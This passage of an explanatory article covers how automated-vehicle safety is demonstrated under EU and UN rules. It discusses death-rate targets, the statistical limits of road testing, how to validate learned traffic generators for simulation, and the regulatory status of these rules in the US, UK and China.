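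As adopted in 2022, the regulation also gives an indicative safety target of at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, for services comparable to existing transport. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk.

At an average of 25 mph, this limit equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, just over a third of the 2025 US rate. Showing that a vehicle meets it through road testing alone would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, by the rule of three. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would need 34 years to drive that many hours.

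Simulated traffic does not easily solve this problem. If each test episode lasts 30 seconds, the limit allows one death in 1.2 billion episodes, so even a very small error in how often the generator produces deadly situations could be larger than the limit itself. In practice, an assessor has to accept an argument that combines several kinds of evidence, and the limit is mainly a guide to how strong that argument needs to be.

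In 2024, the JRC, the Commission's research service, published guidance on applying the regulation. It covers scenario generation and coverage in one appendix and safety targets in another. This separation is sensible because scenario coverage does not establish a death rate. The guidance also includes a section on how scenario-based testing fits with the rest of the safety demonstration.

### What makes a simulation credible?

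According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft GTR emphasised that manufacturers must understand their simulation tools well enough for others to rely on the results and their stated limits. Authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how to assess a virtual toolchain, meaning the simulator together with the models and data that feed it. The steps apply to simulation in general and do not mention learned traffic generators. The last column below shows one way to apply them to such a generator.

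| Step | For any simulator | For a learned generator |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the purpose and limits | State which claims the results will support and what the simulator leaves out | Name the roads, road users and period covered, and say whether the samples are for finding failures or estimating a rate |
| Manage versions and data | Record which version produced each result and where the data came from | Save the trained network, the list of training recordings, the sampling settings and the random seeds |
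| Verify the program | Check that it computes what its designers intended | Check that a saved seed reproduces the same scene, and that filters remove only what they should |
| Validate the results | Compare them with real measurements, using limits set in advance | Compare the traffic with recordings kept out of training |
| Estimate the uncertainty | Work out how errors in the data and the model affect the result | Train several copies on different selections of recordings and see how much the ADS's results vary |

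Validation is the hardest of these steps for a generator. A track test can check the simulated brakes and sensors, but it cannot check whether the simulated traffic is realistic, because the other car on the track follows a script. To check the traffic, the maker needs recordings of real traffic. These should include drives by the ADS itself, so that the maker can check whether the simulated drivers react to it as real people do.

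Suppose the held-out recordings contain 200 moments when the ADS and another driver were both trying to enter the same gap, and the other driver gave way in 120 of them. The maker starts the generator from each of these moments, and the simulated drivers give way in 180. The real share is 60%, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the generator's 90%. Even if the generator's average speeds and distances matched the recordings, driving in its traffic would be much easier for the ADS than driving on the road.

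Rare events are harder to validate because even a large set of recordings contains few of them. If 10,000 hours of held-out recordings contain four wrong-way drivers, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 to 10 per 10,000 hours. A generator that produces two wrong-way drivers in 10,000 hours and one that produces eight are both compatible with the recordings. Measuring the rate to within about 20% would take around 100 wrong-way drivers, or about 250,000 hours of recordings.

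The maker can still use the generator's wrong-way drivers to look for failures. Experts can compare the simulated drivers' movements with crash reconstructions, and engineers can stage some of the encounters on a track to see whether the ADS reacts as it did in simulation. If it fails there too, the failure is real, however often such encounters occur on the road. The credibility assessment should then allow the generator to be used to find such failures, but not to estimate how often they would cause crashes.

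A retrained generator needs a new validation because retraining changes the whole network. A version that handles roundabouts better may handle motorway merges worse. The maker should repeat every comparison using the limits it set before, and rerun the ADS in scenes saved from the old version. If the ADS has fewer collisions in the new version's traffic but just as many in the old scenes, the traffic has become easier and the ADS has not improved.

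The held-out recordings also become weaker evidence each time developers use them to choose between versions. If each of 20 inadequate versions had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. The actual figure would differ because scores on the same recordings aren't fully independent, but the maker still needs recordings that nobody has looked at until the final version is ready. An assessor could keep these recordings and run the comparison.

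### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

The United States voted for the GTR but has not made it law. A country that votes for a GTR is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of it, or to tell the UN in writing why it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027 on possible chapters, including safety cases, advanced testing methods and work zones.

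The United Kingdom also voted for the GTR. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for safety principles meant to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. A Chinese representative told the UN working party in January that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.
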